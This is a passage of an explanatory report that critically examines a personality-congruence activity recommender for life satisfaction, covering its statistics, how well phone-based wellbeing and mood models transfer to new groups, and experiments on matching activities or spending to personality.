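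The intervals are this report's own calculations, not the paper's, and use the usual formula for a percentage's margin of error. For 70% of 151 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 151), or about 7 points. The gain from 61% to 70% is about 14 people.

The congruence model's lead of 14 people could be luck, depending on how often the two models disagreed, which Khwaja and colleagues don't report. If they disagreed on 60 people, the congruence model was right for 37 and the other model for 23. Sixty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 9% of the time. If they disagreed on only 20 people, the same lead would be much stronger evidence that the congruence model is better.

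The score would probably be somewhat lower on new people, for two reasons. First, the researchers also tried random forests and naïve Bayes, a simpler method, but reported only the support vector machine because it did best. Choosing a method by its score on the same 151 people tends to inflate that score. Second, the dataset includes people from five countries. If people in one country tend to give higher satisfaction ratings and also describe their personality differently, the model can learn to recognise the country. Leaving out one person at a time doesn't prevent this, because others from the same country stay in the training data.

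The rival models may be the weakest part of the comparison. The meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues implies an accuracy of about 69% for Big Five self-ratings, but the model using them here was only 57% accurate. A model trained on 150 people will fall short of the ideal, but a gap this large makes the congruence model look like a bigger advance than it may be. The congruence model's 70% accuracy is about what a good model might achieve from the personality questionnaire alone.

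### What does delta measure?

So delta may be mostly the questionnaire score in another form. Khwaja and colleagues did not publish the checks below, which need only their formulas and the invented correlations above.

Rearranging the definition makes the two ingredients easier to see:

delta = 1 − (median ÷ reported) × (1 + C·activities)

The median is the same for everyone, so delta differs between people only because of their reported score and C·activities. In the worked example, changing the reported score from 20 to 40 moved delta by 0.79. Nearly doubling the woman's social time moved it by 0.04, and the same change in C·activities moved it by 0.08 for the person who reported 20. Near the median, one point on the questionnaire changes delta about as much as moving a tenth of all reports from television to socialising.

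Real correlations could be larger than the invented ones, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. Because the shares add up to 1, C·activities is a weighted average of one trait's correlations and can't exceed the largest of them. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* cites an analysis of 200 activities from Goldberg's scales. The ten activities most strongly related to extraversion had an average correlation of .36. For emotional stability, the trait that best predicts life satisfaction, the average for the top ten was only .18. A real person's week also includes activities less related to the trait, so the weighted average will be much closer to zero.

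Everyday acts are also more informative about some traits than others. In *Act-Frequency Signatures of the Big Five* (2017), Chapman and Goldberg searched 400 acts and found 24 typical of extraversion but only six typical of agreeableness.

The congruence model beat the one that used personality alone, even though activities seem to contribute little. This may have been luck. Dividing by the reported score also stretches out the differences between low scorers, which may happen to suit the algorithm. A third possibility, more favourable to Khwaja and colleagues, is that Goldberg's correlations helped by condensing 15 noisy activity shares into five numbers, since a model with five inputs is much easier to train on 150 people than one with 20.

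Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by shuffling the activity records so that each person gets someone else's, recalculating the deltas, and retraining the model. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the activities would contribute nothing, whereas a drop to 57% would mean they matter a great deal.

The sign of delta causes a different problem. Khwaja and colleagues write that behaviour matches personality more closely as each delta decreases, and they expect satisfaction to rise as the match improves. But a decrease means a closer match only while delta is positive, as in a fall from 0.21 to 0.18. When the person who reported 20 started socialising more, delta decreased from −0.58 to −0.65, even though this introvert's behaviour had moved further from their personality. The claim would be true of the absolute value of delta, which ignores the sign.

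This doesn't affect the 70% itself, since the algorithm learns which deltas go with high satisfaction, but it does affect what the figure means. If the boundary between the classes is flat, the model can learn only that a higher delta is better or that a lower one is, whereas the congruence theory implies that a delta near zero is best. A support vector machine can have a curved boundary, which could capture this, but Khwaja and colleagues don't state whether theirs was flat or curved.

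Some people also cannot reach zero, whatever they do. If the woman who reported 40 were socialising at every prompt, her C·activities would be 0.30 and her exhibited extraversion 39, still below the score she reported. Someone who reported 20 and did nothing but read would exhibit 27. Exhibited scores stay so close to the median that the people with the best match are mostly those with average personalities, however they spend their time.

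Part of the trouble is that the formulas combine different kinds of numbers. Goldberg's correlations describe how often people do things. According to the SAPA Project's *Interests*, the answers on his activity scales run from "Never in my life" to "More than 10 times in the past year". The model applies these correlations to shares of time, without comparing the shares with what is normal. If a man watches an average amount of television, the model still shifts him slightly towards introversion.

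Delta also depends on where the questionnaire's scale starts. If the same answers produced scores from 0 to 40 instead of 10 to 50, the woman's reported score would be 30 and the median 20. Her delta would be 0.30 instead of 0.21.

These faults look fixable. A revised model could express both profiles in standard deviations from the group's average, so that an extravert's activities could score as extraverted as her questionnaire. It could then use the absolute gap between the two profiles. Time-use data could replace the yearly frequencies. BPS Research Digest (2018) describes a study in which people reported how long they had spent on nine activities the previous day. Extraverts were more likely to have socialised, and conscientious people had spent longer working or studying.

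### From a prediction to lists of good and bad activities

The classifier predicts whether someone is satisfied with life from their personality and mix of activities. To turn it into a recommender, Khwaja and colleagues keep the user's personality fixed, run thousands of hypothetical activity mixes through the classifier, and find the ones it labels as high satisfaction.

In the experiments, the five deltas were not equally important, and the proportions between activities mattered more than the exact amounts. The researchers concluded that no single lifestyle is best for a person and that a range of acceptable ones is more useful, so they did not search for the one mix of activities that brings all five deltas closest to zero.

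To keep the search manageable, the researchers vary only activities that differ a lot between people. Most people spend similar shares of the day on activities like work and meals, and have little freedom to change them. Eight of the 15 categories met this criterion in the data from their second study group. They give the cut-off as a variance above 0.1, but eight shares that add up to less than 1 can't all vary that much, so they may mean a standard deviation. The eight activities together take up 90% of the user's time, and the other seven take up the remaining 10%.

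The system then goes through every way of dividing 0.9 among eight activities in steps of 0.1. This is like handing out nine tokens, each worth a tenth of the user's time, to eight activities. The number of ways to do it is

16! ÷ (9! × 7!) = 11,440

if an activity may receive no tokens at all. For each of these combinations, the system calculates the exhibited personality, works out the five deltas against the user's reported personality, and runs the classifier. It collects the combinations labelled high and notes the lowest and highest share of each activity among them. These ranges form the user's whitelist. The combinations labelled low produce a blacklist in the same way.

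The steps are coarse. If the prompts cover 12 hours of the day, each token represents more than an hour, so the system can't distinguish a daily half-hour walk from no walk. Many of the combinations are also absurd, such as exercising for 90% of the time.

Summarising the combinations as ranges also loses information. For example, a simplified classifier might use only extraversion and label a week good when delta is below 0.2. If the woman who reported 40 spends 20% of her time socialising, 10% exercising and the rest on neutral activities, C·activities is 0.07 and delta is 0.198, so the week is good. If she replaces the exercise with a neutral activity, delta rises to 0.205 and the week is bad. Socialising for 20% of the time is therefore on both lists.

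The ranges can also be very wide. In this example, the good range for socialising runs from 0 to 90%, because exercising for 70% of the time is enough to make a week good without any socialising. The bad range runs from 0 to 30%. Advice to socialise for between 0 and 90% of her time would not help her much. The ranges will differ with five traits, but taking the lowest and highest values from thousands of combinations will tend to widen them.

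The small influence of activities on delta matters even more here than it did for accuracy, because activities are the only thing a recommender can change. Across all 11,440 combinations, the woman's delta for extraversion runs from 0.05 to 0.32. For the person who reported 20, it runs from −0.91 to −0.37. The ranges don't overlap, so no combination of activities could give one of them the other's delta. For some users, every combination may fall on the same side of the boundary. The system would then accept all of their possible activities or none of them, based only on their answers to the personality questionnaire.

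Khwaja and colleagues compared the lists with how 256 people at a UK university spent their time. This tests whether the ranges describe satisfied people, but not whether following the ranges helps.

An app would also need a rule for choosing its next suggestion, since the lists contain no ranking score. It might suggest the activity that falls furthest below its good range. A user who never exercises, and whose good range for exercise starts at 10%, would get a suggestion to go for a run.

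### What came after the congruence model

In a conference poster, Khwaja and colleagues named randomised trials as the next step, and their paper mentions a finished tool that suggests daily activities. Two studies from 2021 moved to a commercial mental health app and addressed different questions. *Personality and Engagement with Digital Mental Health Interventions* followed 126 people who used such an app for a week and found that personality was related to which content they used and how they rated it. These results measure engagement and liking, so they don't show whether the content helped them.

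The other study, *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues, 2021), involved 218 people and an app with 102 activities, such as relaxation recordings and journaling exercises. Some participants filled in a personality questionnaire, and others chose which phone data they would share. The researchers told both groups that the app would personalise its recommendations, but it picked them at random so that everyone would get recommendations of the same quality. Half of these participants also received a daily email suggesting an activity, while the other half got only a reminder to use the app.

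Participants said they preferred guidance, but their use of the app suggested that a mix of guidance and free choice kept them more engaged. They also said they would much rather answer a questionnaire than share phone data, yet the data source did not affect how much they used the app. Pieritz and colleagues included a control group that had heard nothing about personalisation, and report that the comparison confirmed a placebo effect. A trial of real congruence recommendations would therefore need a comparison group that also believes its suggestions are personal, because that belief alone could produce a benefit.

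Newer designs no longer match activities to traits. *Who Benefits from Which Activity?* (Kuper, Kroencke and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this change, as it found little sign among 12,703 people that personality determines who gains from which leisure activity. One alternative is to learn from the user's own past, as Rodríguez Rodríguez (2026) does in *Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis*. Aleksandar Matic, a co-author of the congruence paper, was one of that project's supervisors.

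The project used phone records and short surveys from 49 students at Dartmouth College in the US. The method describes each day by 17 variables, including sleep, study hours, calls and time spent moving, each measured against that student's usual level. It finds the ten past days most similar to today and keeps those on which the student was happier than usual. The largest differences between those days and today become the recommendations. For one student on a fairly low day, four of the ten similar days had been happier than usual. On those four days, the student had slept more, had more company, used the phone more, studied less and been less physically active than on the low day.

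This avoids borrowed correlations and needs no theory of personality, but it leaves out the six similar days that weren't better. If today is unusual, for instance because the student slept badly, most of the similar days will have been a little more normal, whether they were happy or not. The model could then recommend "sleep more" even if sleep makes no difference to happiness. Comparing the four better days with the other six would deal with this.

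The method also needs many happiness ratings from each user, but the students rated only 220 of the 4,753 recorded days. Predicting a rating from the student's own average gave an error of 0.53 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.71 using the average of all students. Rodríguez Rodríguez takes this as evidence for a personalised approach. But part of the improvement is automatic, because each student's average includes the rating being predicted, and 17 of the 38 students who gave any ratings gave only one or two. A general model had an AUC of 0.61 when identifying the better days of eight students who were not in its training data.

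The better days in this dataset also had higher recorded stress on average. An app should not recommend more stress, so someone has to decide which patterns are suitable as advice.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, add two things that the congruence model lacks: the cost of an activity and the option of recommending nothing. They define the net benefit of an outing as

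net benefit = enjoyment − travel cost + unpredictable factors

where travel cost includes both time and money. Under one of their rules, the system makes a suggestion only if the probability that the net benefit is at least zero exceeds a chosen threshold. Imagine a concert with an expected enjoyment of 5 and a travel cost of 4, where the unpredictable part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The probability of a non-negative result is about 69%, so a system with a threshold of 80% stays silent. If the same concert were nearby, with a travel cost of 2, the probability would be 93% and the system would suggest it.

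Their other rule limits regret, the difference in net benefit between the suggested activity and the best one available. A concert with a net benefit of 1 passes the first rule if the estimate is certain enough, but if visiting a friend would have a net benefit of 3, the regret is 2. The system makes no suggestion when the expected regret exceeds a set limit. This standard is demanding because people choosing for themselves don't always find the best option either.

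Uğurel and Yabe tested both rules on simulated travellers, whose profiles include Big Five traits. They chose simulation because a real study can't show what the same person would have experienced without the suggestion. A randomised trial could still estimate the average effect of suggestions. A simulation can show that the rules behave sensibly if its assumptions about people are right. But both rules depend on an estimate of the person's enjoyment, and a simulation can't show how accurate that estimate would be for real people.

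Few activity recommenders have been tested much on real users. *Personalization strategies in digital mental health interventions*, a systematic review, identified three clear cases of machine learning used to personalise programmes for depressive symptoms. All three recommended activities or other content, and they were tested on 15, 126 and 17 people. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) describes a system that applies fixed rules to sensor signals to suggest ways of regaining happiness, such as exercise, and notes that the system had not yet been evaluated with real users.

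Larger datasets may at least improve the predictions. Clemens Stachl, who led the study of personality and phone use, and his team are combining several large collections of smartphone data with personality questionnaires in the University of St. Gallen's *ACTWELL* project, which runs from 2023 to 2027. They plan to predict wellbeing from activities, surroundings and traits together, and to examine how much each activity's influence varies from person to person. The congruence model based this variation on Goldberg's table.

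## Do these models work on people they were not built on?

Models that infer mood or depression from phone data usually do little better than guessing when researchers test them on people from another year or another country. Researchers have run far fewer such tests on models that predict life satisfaction. The congruence model has had one, on a second group of people, and the results look good but are reported without the figures needed to interpret them.

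### Why accuracy falls on a new group

With 150 people and dozens of measures, a few measures will correlate with satisfaction by chance in that group and nowhere else. A flexible model will use them, which is called overfitting. In *Personality Trait Inference via Mobile Phone Sensors*, Sze, Herrero and Garriga (2024) give overfitting as the reason early studies with small samples reported high accuracy at predicting personality from phones and larger studies did not.

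The new people may also differ from those the model was built on. Sze and colleagues studied 144 students at the London School of Economics, whose neuroticism scores averaged 21.3, compared with 29.7 in a BBC survey of 386,375 British residents. The same behaviour can also have different causes in different groups. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* that someone who stays at home for days may be severely depressed, but may also have flu, work from home or be looking after children. Fewer of those explanations are likely among students on one campus.

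When the data was collected also matters. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and fitness-tracker data from students at one US university for ten weeks every spring from 2018 to 2021. Daily step counts fell by nearly half when the pandemic arrived. A simple model trained on 100 of the students could tell which of the four years a day's data came from 91% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When years are this easy to tell apart, a model can easily learn patterns that hold in only one of them. Ordinary seasons have a milder effect. In *The temporal dynamics of the association between daily physical activity and life satisfaction*, both walking and life satisfaction peaked in summer. Phones also differ in what they record. The review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* lists hardware differences among the weaknesses of a study of 16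 people.

Another problem is how researchers define "satisfied". Khwaja and colleagues split each of their two groups at its own median. Suppose the median answer is 7 in one group and 8 in the other, and anyone above the median counts as satisfied. A person who answers 8 would count as satisfied in the first group and dissatisfied in the second. About half of every group counts as satisfied under this rule, however happy the group is as a whole. The alternative is to take the cut-off from the training data and apply it unchanged to everyone else, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) do in *EmoPhone*, a study of momentary feelings among Korean students.

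### A ladder of tests

The easiest test splits a dataset by record, so the same person can appear in both the training data and the test data. *Predicting Depression From Smartphone Behavioral Markers* (Opoku Asare, Terhorst and colleagues, 2021) used 1,374 depression questionnaires from 629 people. Its best models predicted from phone use whether a questionnaire indicated depression, with 96% to 98% accuracy. Always guessing "not depressed" would have been right 83% of the time.

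Differences between people made up about 76% of the variation in these questionnaire scores, so one person's answers tended to be alike. If a person's questionnaires are split between the training and test data, a model can identify them from their phone habits and repeat their earlier result. Opoku Asare and colleagues describe balancing depression status across the parts of their dataset, but they don't mention keeping each person's questionnaires in the same part. The 98% result may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model works for a new user.

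In *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) asked 678 students in eight countries about their mood throughout the day and trained models to separate negative moods from the rest. On new people from the same country, the average AUC was .51, where .50 is guessing. They then moved half of each tested person's reports into the training data, removed an equal number of other reports to keep its size the same, and tested on the remaining half. The AUC rose to .85.

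This could work for users whose mood ratings an app has been collecting for some weeks, but not for someone who installed the app today. Even for existing users, .85 is probably too high. The reports came about every half hour and the researchers split them at random, so a model could learn from a person's mood at 10:00 and 11:00 and then be tested on their mood at 10:30. Zhang and colleagues trained on the earlier part of each person's month and tested on the last part, which is closer to what an app would have to do, and got an average AUC of .60.

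Each row of this table removes something that the training and test data had in common.

| Test | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of records | Some of a person's answers | The person, often the same day |
| Later records | A person's later weeks | The person |
| Leaving out people | The people | Place, season, recruitment, questionnaire |
| Leaving out a site, country or year | The people, and the place or time | Most of the study's methods |
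| Separately recruited cohort | People, place, time and recruitment | Often the questionnaire |
| Live trial | How people respond to the system | Nothing by design |

The congruence model's 70% accuracy comes from leaving out one person at a time. A live trial differs from the other tests because the system's suggestions can change the behaviour it predicts from.

### The second test of the congruence model

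Khwaja and colleagues recruited their second group by emailing students and staff at a large UK university, and 256 people completed the study between January and March 2019. The researchers considered testing on this group more rigorous than cross-validation because the two groups differed in age, education, nationality and the season in which they took part.

For each satisfied person in the new group, the researchers calculated the model's "good" ranges of activity for someone with that personality, then checked whether the person's actual week of activity fell inside them. They did the same for dissatisfied people, using the "bad" ranges.

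| | Satisfied people inside their good ranges | Dissatisfied people inside their bad ranges |
|---|---|---|
| All eight activities | 51% | 74% |
| At least five of the eight | 71% | 92% |

Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the model infers good and bad activities "with accuracy up to 92%". That figure covers only dissatisfied people, whereas accuracy usually counts correct and incorrect classifications of both satisfied and dissatisfied people. Interpreting it also requires knowing how many satisfied people fell inside their own bad ranges, which they don't report.

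The next table shows why this matters, using invented numbers for 100 dissatisfied and 100 satisfied people. It compares each person's week with their bad ranges.

| Invented example | Dissatisfied people inside | Satisfied people inside | Chance that a person inside is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide ranges | 92 | 92 | 50% |
| Fairly wide ranges | 92 | 69 | 57% |
| Selective ranges | 92 | 23 | 80% |

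The hit rate is 92% in every row. It would be useful in the bottom row, but in the top row it carries no information because falling inside the ranges is equally common in both groups. In that case, telling a user that their week matches the bad ranges would be no better than guessing.

The widths of the ranges would help show which row is closest to the truth, but Khwaja and colleagues don't report those either, and their method tends to produce wide ranges. They take the higher figures for dissatisfied people as a sign that the model is better at finding harmful activities, but the figures may be higher only because the bad ranges are wider than the good ones.

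The percentages are also an odd combination. Suppose a satisfied person had the same, independent chance of falling inside the range for each activity. That chance would have to be about 92% for 51% of satisfied people to be inside on all eight, since 0.92 to the eighth power is about 0.51. More than 99% would then be inside on at least five. The actual figure was 71%, so nearly three in ten satisfied people fell outside the range on four or more activities.

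One possible reason is that the activities share a fixed total of time, so someone who spends most of the week on one activity has little time for the others. Another is that some people have no good ranges, because the model labels every possible week as bad for them. These people would count as misses on all eight activities, and the hit rate would partly reflect how people answered the personality questionnaire. Khwaja and colleagues could check this by counting the people with no good ranges.

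They could have run a simpler test on the same 256 people by counting how often the classifier was right about them and comparing that with the 70% from the first group. The recommender as a whole was also not finished before the second test began, because they used the new group's data in choosing the eight activities.

### Depression and mood in larger and more varied groups

Phone-based models of depression and mood have had harder tests. Müller and colleagues used two weeks of location data per person to identify people with at least mild symptoms of depression, both among 57 students at one US university and among 5,262 users of a mood-tracking app across the United States. The AUC was .82 for the students and .57 for the app users.

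The researchers fitted new models in each group, so the gap doesn't show that a model built on one group fails on the other. The same procedure found a much weaker pattern among the app users, even though there were far more of them. Chance may explain part of the gap. If about half of the 57 students had symptoms, the margin of error around their .82 is roughly 0.11 in either direction. The timing also differed, as the students took part in spring 2020, while the pandemic was spreading, and recruitment of the app users ended that February.

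Variety among people does not seem to be the whole problem. Müller and colleagues built separate models for groups of similar people, such as women aged 16 to 25, but the average AUC was .52 and the best was .65. They suggest that students at one university share rules and routines as well as an age group, so a student who departs from the usual pattern is more likely to have a reason connected with mental health.

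Xu and colleagues tested whether models transfer between groups by running 18 algorithms on their four yearly datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for students with and without symptoms, which is 50% for guessing. The best algorithm reached 69% when trained on the first 80% of each student's records in a year and tested on the rest. The same algorithm fell to 50% when trained on three years and tested on the fourth. An algorithm built to transfer between datasets did best on the left-out years, with 55%. It reached only 57% when trained on returning students in one year and tested on the same students in another, so training on the same people helped little after a year or more.

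Models did no better when moved between countries. When Meegahapola and colleagues trained a mood model in one country and tested it in the other seven, the average AUC was between .46 and .55, depending on the training country. Training on seven countries and testing on the eighth gave AUCs of .41 to .56. The British model scored .32 in Mexico, meaning it ranked negative moods below the others more often than above them. A few unusual participants could produce such a result in a small sample. Adding some of each tested person's own reports raised the averages to between .66 and .73, still below the .78 to .98 that the same approach achieved within a country.

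### Tests from 2026

Newer methods have not removed the problem. In a study that appeared in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 53,139 reports of momentary feelings from 282 students at one Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Phones and wristbands supplied the behavioural data. For each test, they tried many model types and reported the best AUC for each of four states: pleasantness, arousal (how energised a person feels), stress and the disturbance of being interrupted.

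| Test | Stress | Average of the four states |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, later in the month | .63 | .60 |
| New people, same year | .55 | .57 |
| Another year | .53 | .54 |

Even these figures slightly overstate performance because they come from the best model for each state. Methods designed to transfer between people or years did not beat ordinary decision-tree models. Zhang and colleagues caution that the years differed in participants, devices and questionnaires, so the fall between the last two rows has no single explanation.

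Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, using data from six of the eight countries that Meegahapola and colleagues had studied. In federated learning, each country keeps its own data and shares only updates to a common model. Kalpande and colleagues added a private part to the model for each country, which can use measures that other countries lack. Their system reached an average AUC of .74 on new people. Ordinary models trained on the pooled data mostly stayed below .55 in four of the countries.

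The system always trained on other people from the country it was tested in, so this test doesn't show that a model can move to a new country. The .74 is also probably too high, because the researchers chose the network design, the way of combining updates and the length of training by their scores on the same held-out people. The samples were small as well. India had 19 participants, so each round of testing there used about four. In China, the system scored about .52, while the best ordinary models scored .61 to .62. Kalpande and colleagues blame missing data, which had forced them to drop 17 measures there.

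*OAK-Mind* (November 2026), which uses language models to infer changes in mental health from phone data, still describes generalisation as a challenge for the field.

All these studies predict depression or momentary mood. Life satisfaction is steadier than mood, so several weeks of data might be more informative about it, but it also depends on things a phone records poorly. *Satisfaction with Life Manifests in Physical Activity Patterns Captured with Smartphones* provides the closest evidence, a cross-validated correlation of .18 across four pooled samples. For bell-shaped scores split at the median, this corresponds to an AUC of about .58, close to the figure for depression among Müller and colleagues' app users.

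Four separately collected samples allow a harder test, in which a model is trained on three samples and predicts the fourth, until each has been left out once. If cross-validation mixes people from all four, the model can use differences between the samples. For example, if people in one sample were both more active and more satisfied than the rest, activity would help predict satisfaction in the pooled data, even if the two were unrelated within every sample.

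### What would a sound validation report?

*PULSE* (2026), which describes a phone-based system for supporting cancer survivors, argues for separate evaluations across populations, within a population and with personalised models. A single accuracy figure cannot cover all these situations. For an activity recommender, the developers would finish the model and fix the cut-off for "satisfied" before applying both to a new cohort. They would then report how often the model is right about satisfied people and about dissatisfied people, with margins of error. If the system recommends ranges, they would also publish the width of each range and the share of each group that falls inside it.

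Studies should also report calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives each person in a large group a 70% chance of being satisfied, about 70% of them are satisfied. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks people.

Calibration can fail even when the link between behaviour and satisfaction stays the same. Suppose half of the training group is satisfied, and the model gives a man with a certain pattern of activity a 70% chance. His odds are 7 to 3, so the pattern is 7/3 times as common among satisfied people as among dissatisfied people. In a new group where only 30% are satisfied, the starting odds are 3 to 7, and

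new odds = 3/7 × 7/3 = 1

His real chance is 50%, but the model still predicts 70%. An app that offers help only to people whose predicted chance is below 60% would not offer it to him. Resetting the cut-off for "satisfied" to each group's median hides this error, because about half of the new group then counts as satisfied by definition.

The results also need to be compared with a simple baseline. In the study by Müller and colleagues, basic facts about the app users that a short form can collect, such as age, gender and education, gave an AUC of .59, slightly better than the .57 from two weeks of location data. Combining both with step counts gave only .60. For the congruence model, the natural baseline is the personality questionnaire alone. Testing it on the same 256 people would show whether the activity data improve the prediction of satisfaction.

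Finally, an average can hide groups for whom the model fails, as it did in China for Kalpande and colleagues. Müller and colleagues checked nearly 200 overlapping subgroups defined by age, gender, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and how urban an area was. Predictions were not systematically worse for small subgroups than for large ones, but they were repeatedly among the worst for people in rural areas. Such checks need many participants. In a subgroup of 30 people, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes more than 300 people.

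## Does matching activities to personality make people more satisfied?

Matching activities to personality can briefly improve people's mood, but there is little evidence that it makes them more satisfied with life. In the clearest experiment, researchers gave 79 students a small voucher and measured their mood until they had spent it. Two trials, each a week long, had conflicting results on whether introverts benefit less than extraverts from acting outgoing. A six-week trial of a personalised wellbeing app had good results, but didn't include a version without the personalisation.

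### Why an accurate model can give useless advice

Suppose a survey of 200 people finds that those who exercise are more often satisfied with life:

| Invented survey | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise regularly | 60 | 40 |
| Don't exercise | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a model predicts that people who exercise are satisfied with their lives and that everyone else is not, and it is right 60% of the time. An app built on this model then leads all 100 non-exercisers to start exercising.

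If exercise caused the whole difference, about 60 of these 100 people would end up satisfied, up from 40. But satisfied people may just feel more like exercising, in which case the app would change 100 people's habits and still leave only 40 satisfied. The model uses only exercise as its input, so it would label all 100 as satisfied, and the app's statistics would show a large improvement that hadn't happened.

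The survey results would look the same in both cases, and surveying a new group would not change that, so only an experiment can distinguish them. If the developers send the suggestion to a random half of the non-exercisers, any later difference in satisfaction between the halves comes from the suggestion or from chance.

Matching has to pass a further test. It isn't enough for an activity to help some personalities more than others, because the difference must also change which activity is best for them. Here are some invented gains in life satisfaction, in standard deviations:

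| | Socialising | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverts | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Introverts | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Extraverts gain twice as much from socialising as introverts do, but socialising is the best advice for both groups, so the app could skip the personality questionnaire. The questionnaire would be worth having if introverts gained 0.3 from reading, because reading would then be the best advice for them.

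### Spending that fits personality

Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2016), in *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality*, studied the match between spending and personality, first with bank records and then with an experiment. 150,000 customers of a UK-based bank received a survey by email, and 1,013 completed it. After exclusions, the researchers had personality and life satisfaction scores and six months of transactions for 625 people.

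They sorted the spending into 59 categories and asked 100 online workers to imagine each category as a person and rate its personality. The workers rated books as introverted, for example, and pubs as extraverted. They then averaged the ratings for the categories each customer had bought from to get a personality profile of the customer's "shopping basket". The match score measured how close this profile was to the customer's own.

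People tended to buy what suited their personalities. Customers one standard deviation above average in extraversion spent about £52 more a year on pub nights than customers one standard deviation below. This slightly weakens the case for a recommender, since many users may already be doing what it would suggest.

Customers whose spending better matched their personality were also more satisfied with life, but the link was weak. Match, age, gender, income and total spending together explained only about 1% of the variation in satisfaction. When Matz and colleagues added the personality of the customers and of their baskets to the analysis, the link between match and satisfaction narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = .062), although it was significant when they excluded essential spending. They point out that match had a stronger effect than income, but income had no clear effect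 in this sample, so the comparison doesn't show that match matters much.

People with unusual personalities are further from most baskets, so they should have lower match scores, but the correlation in the supplementary table is positive (.47). The table may list the distance between the profiles, before the researchers reversed it to make high scores mean a good match. If the main analysis also used the unreversed distance, the link between matching and satisfaction would be the opposite of the one reported.

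Matz and colleagues accept that satisfied people may simply be better at recognising what they need, and they warn against basing advice on the bank data. An introvert is unlikely to become happier by spending more on accountants' fees and home insurance, the two most introverted categories in the university's summary of the study.

Their experiment tests cause and effect directly. They invited the most and least extraverted thirds of a group of 142 students, and 79 took part. Each received a £7 voucher for either a bar or a bookshop, chosen at random. The students rated their positive feelings before getting the voucher, when they received it, when they spent it, and after at least half an hour of drinking or reading. This table shows the change from the first rating to the average of the other three, calculated from the published group averages. The standard deviation of the first rating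 was about 8 points.

| | Bar voucher | Book voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverts | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Introverts | −0.9 | +4.5 |

Almost all of the matching effect comes from the introverts, who did much better with books. Extraverts were about equally happy with either.

Even the introverts' result is less certain than it looks. By chance, the introverts who received book vouchers started nearly 5 points below those who received bar vouchers. Afterwards, the two groups were less than 1 point apart. The matching effect was statistically significant after the standard adjustment for starting scores, but with only 43 introverts, the result depends heavily on that adjustment. Some of the book-voucher group's gain could be unusually low scores returning to normal.

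The experiment also compared only one bar with one bookshop, and it measured mood, so it can't show that a year of well-matched purchases would raise anyone's life satisfaction.

### Should introverts act like introverts?

In two trials, researchers told everyone to behave the same way, rather than matching activities to personality, and looked at who benefited. If people do best when their behaviour suits their personality, introverts should gain little from a week of acting extraverted, or even suffer from it.

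In *Costs and benefits of acting extraverted*, Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie (2019) randomly assigned 147 adults to follow one of two instructions for a week. According to an article for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, one group was told to be "bold, talkative, outgoing, active, and assertive" with other people, and the other to be unassuming, sensitive, calm and modest. Another 76 people received no instructions.

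According to BPS's *"Act more like an extravert" intervention has "wholly positive" benefits for many* (2018), people who acted extraverted reported more positive feelings on average than those who acted modestly, both in surveys during the week and when looking back on it. They also felt more authentic and weren't more tired. Compared with people given no instructions, though, they reported more positive feelings only when looking back.

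Introverts changed their behaviour less than others did. They felt better in the moment but didn't remember the week as a happier one. Looking back, they reported more tiredness, more negative feelings and less authenticity. BPS suggests these negative reports may partly reflect a memory bias, because introverts don't expect to enjoy acting extraverted. Even so, how they remember the week may matter more for life satisfaction, which people judge by looking back.

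In *Experimental Manipulation of Extraverted and Introverted Behavior and Its Effects on Well-Being* (Margolis and Lyubomirsky, 2020), 131 US students tried to be talkative, assertive and spontaneous for one week, and deliberate, quiet and reserved for another, in random order. The researchers chose these words to make the two weeks sound almost equally appealing, and told students that each kind of behaviour was beneficial. The students also wrote down five specific plans for each week.

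The table shows the average change over each week in standard deviations.

| | Extraverted, first week | Extraverted, second week | Introverted, first week | Introverted, second week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | +0.30 | +0.67 | −0.56 | −0.54 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.23 | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

Life satisfaction changed much less than feelings, but both differed by a statistically significant amount between the extraverted and introverted weeks. The trial had no group without instructions, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the extraverted week raising wellbeing and how much from the introverted week lowering it. Expectations probably affected the results too. Negative feelings fell in both groups during the first week, perhaps because the students had heard that the exercise would do them good.

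Introverts benefited about as much as extraverts. On the main personality questionnaire, extraversion had almost no correlation with the difference in life satisfaction between the two weeks (.00), and only a weak one with the difference in positive feelings (.11). A second questionnaire suggested that extraverts gained slightly more positive feeling (.21), but the correlation for life satisfaction was again close to zero (−.04). With 131 people, the margin of error on these correlations is about .17 in either direction, so there could still be a modest advantage for extraverts that the trial didn't detect.

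Earlier experiments mostly agree with this one. Margolis and Lyubomirsky cite studies in which introverts gained as much as extraverts from acting extraverted in a ten-minute discussion, or from talking to a stranger on the way to work. Those tests were short, and a week may be long enough for fatigue to build up. But duration alone can't explain why the Australian trial found drawbacks, because the US trial also lasted a week. The two trials also differed in their instructions, comparison groups and students, and chance may have contributed.

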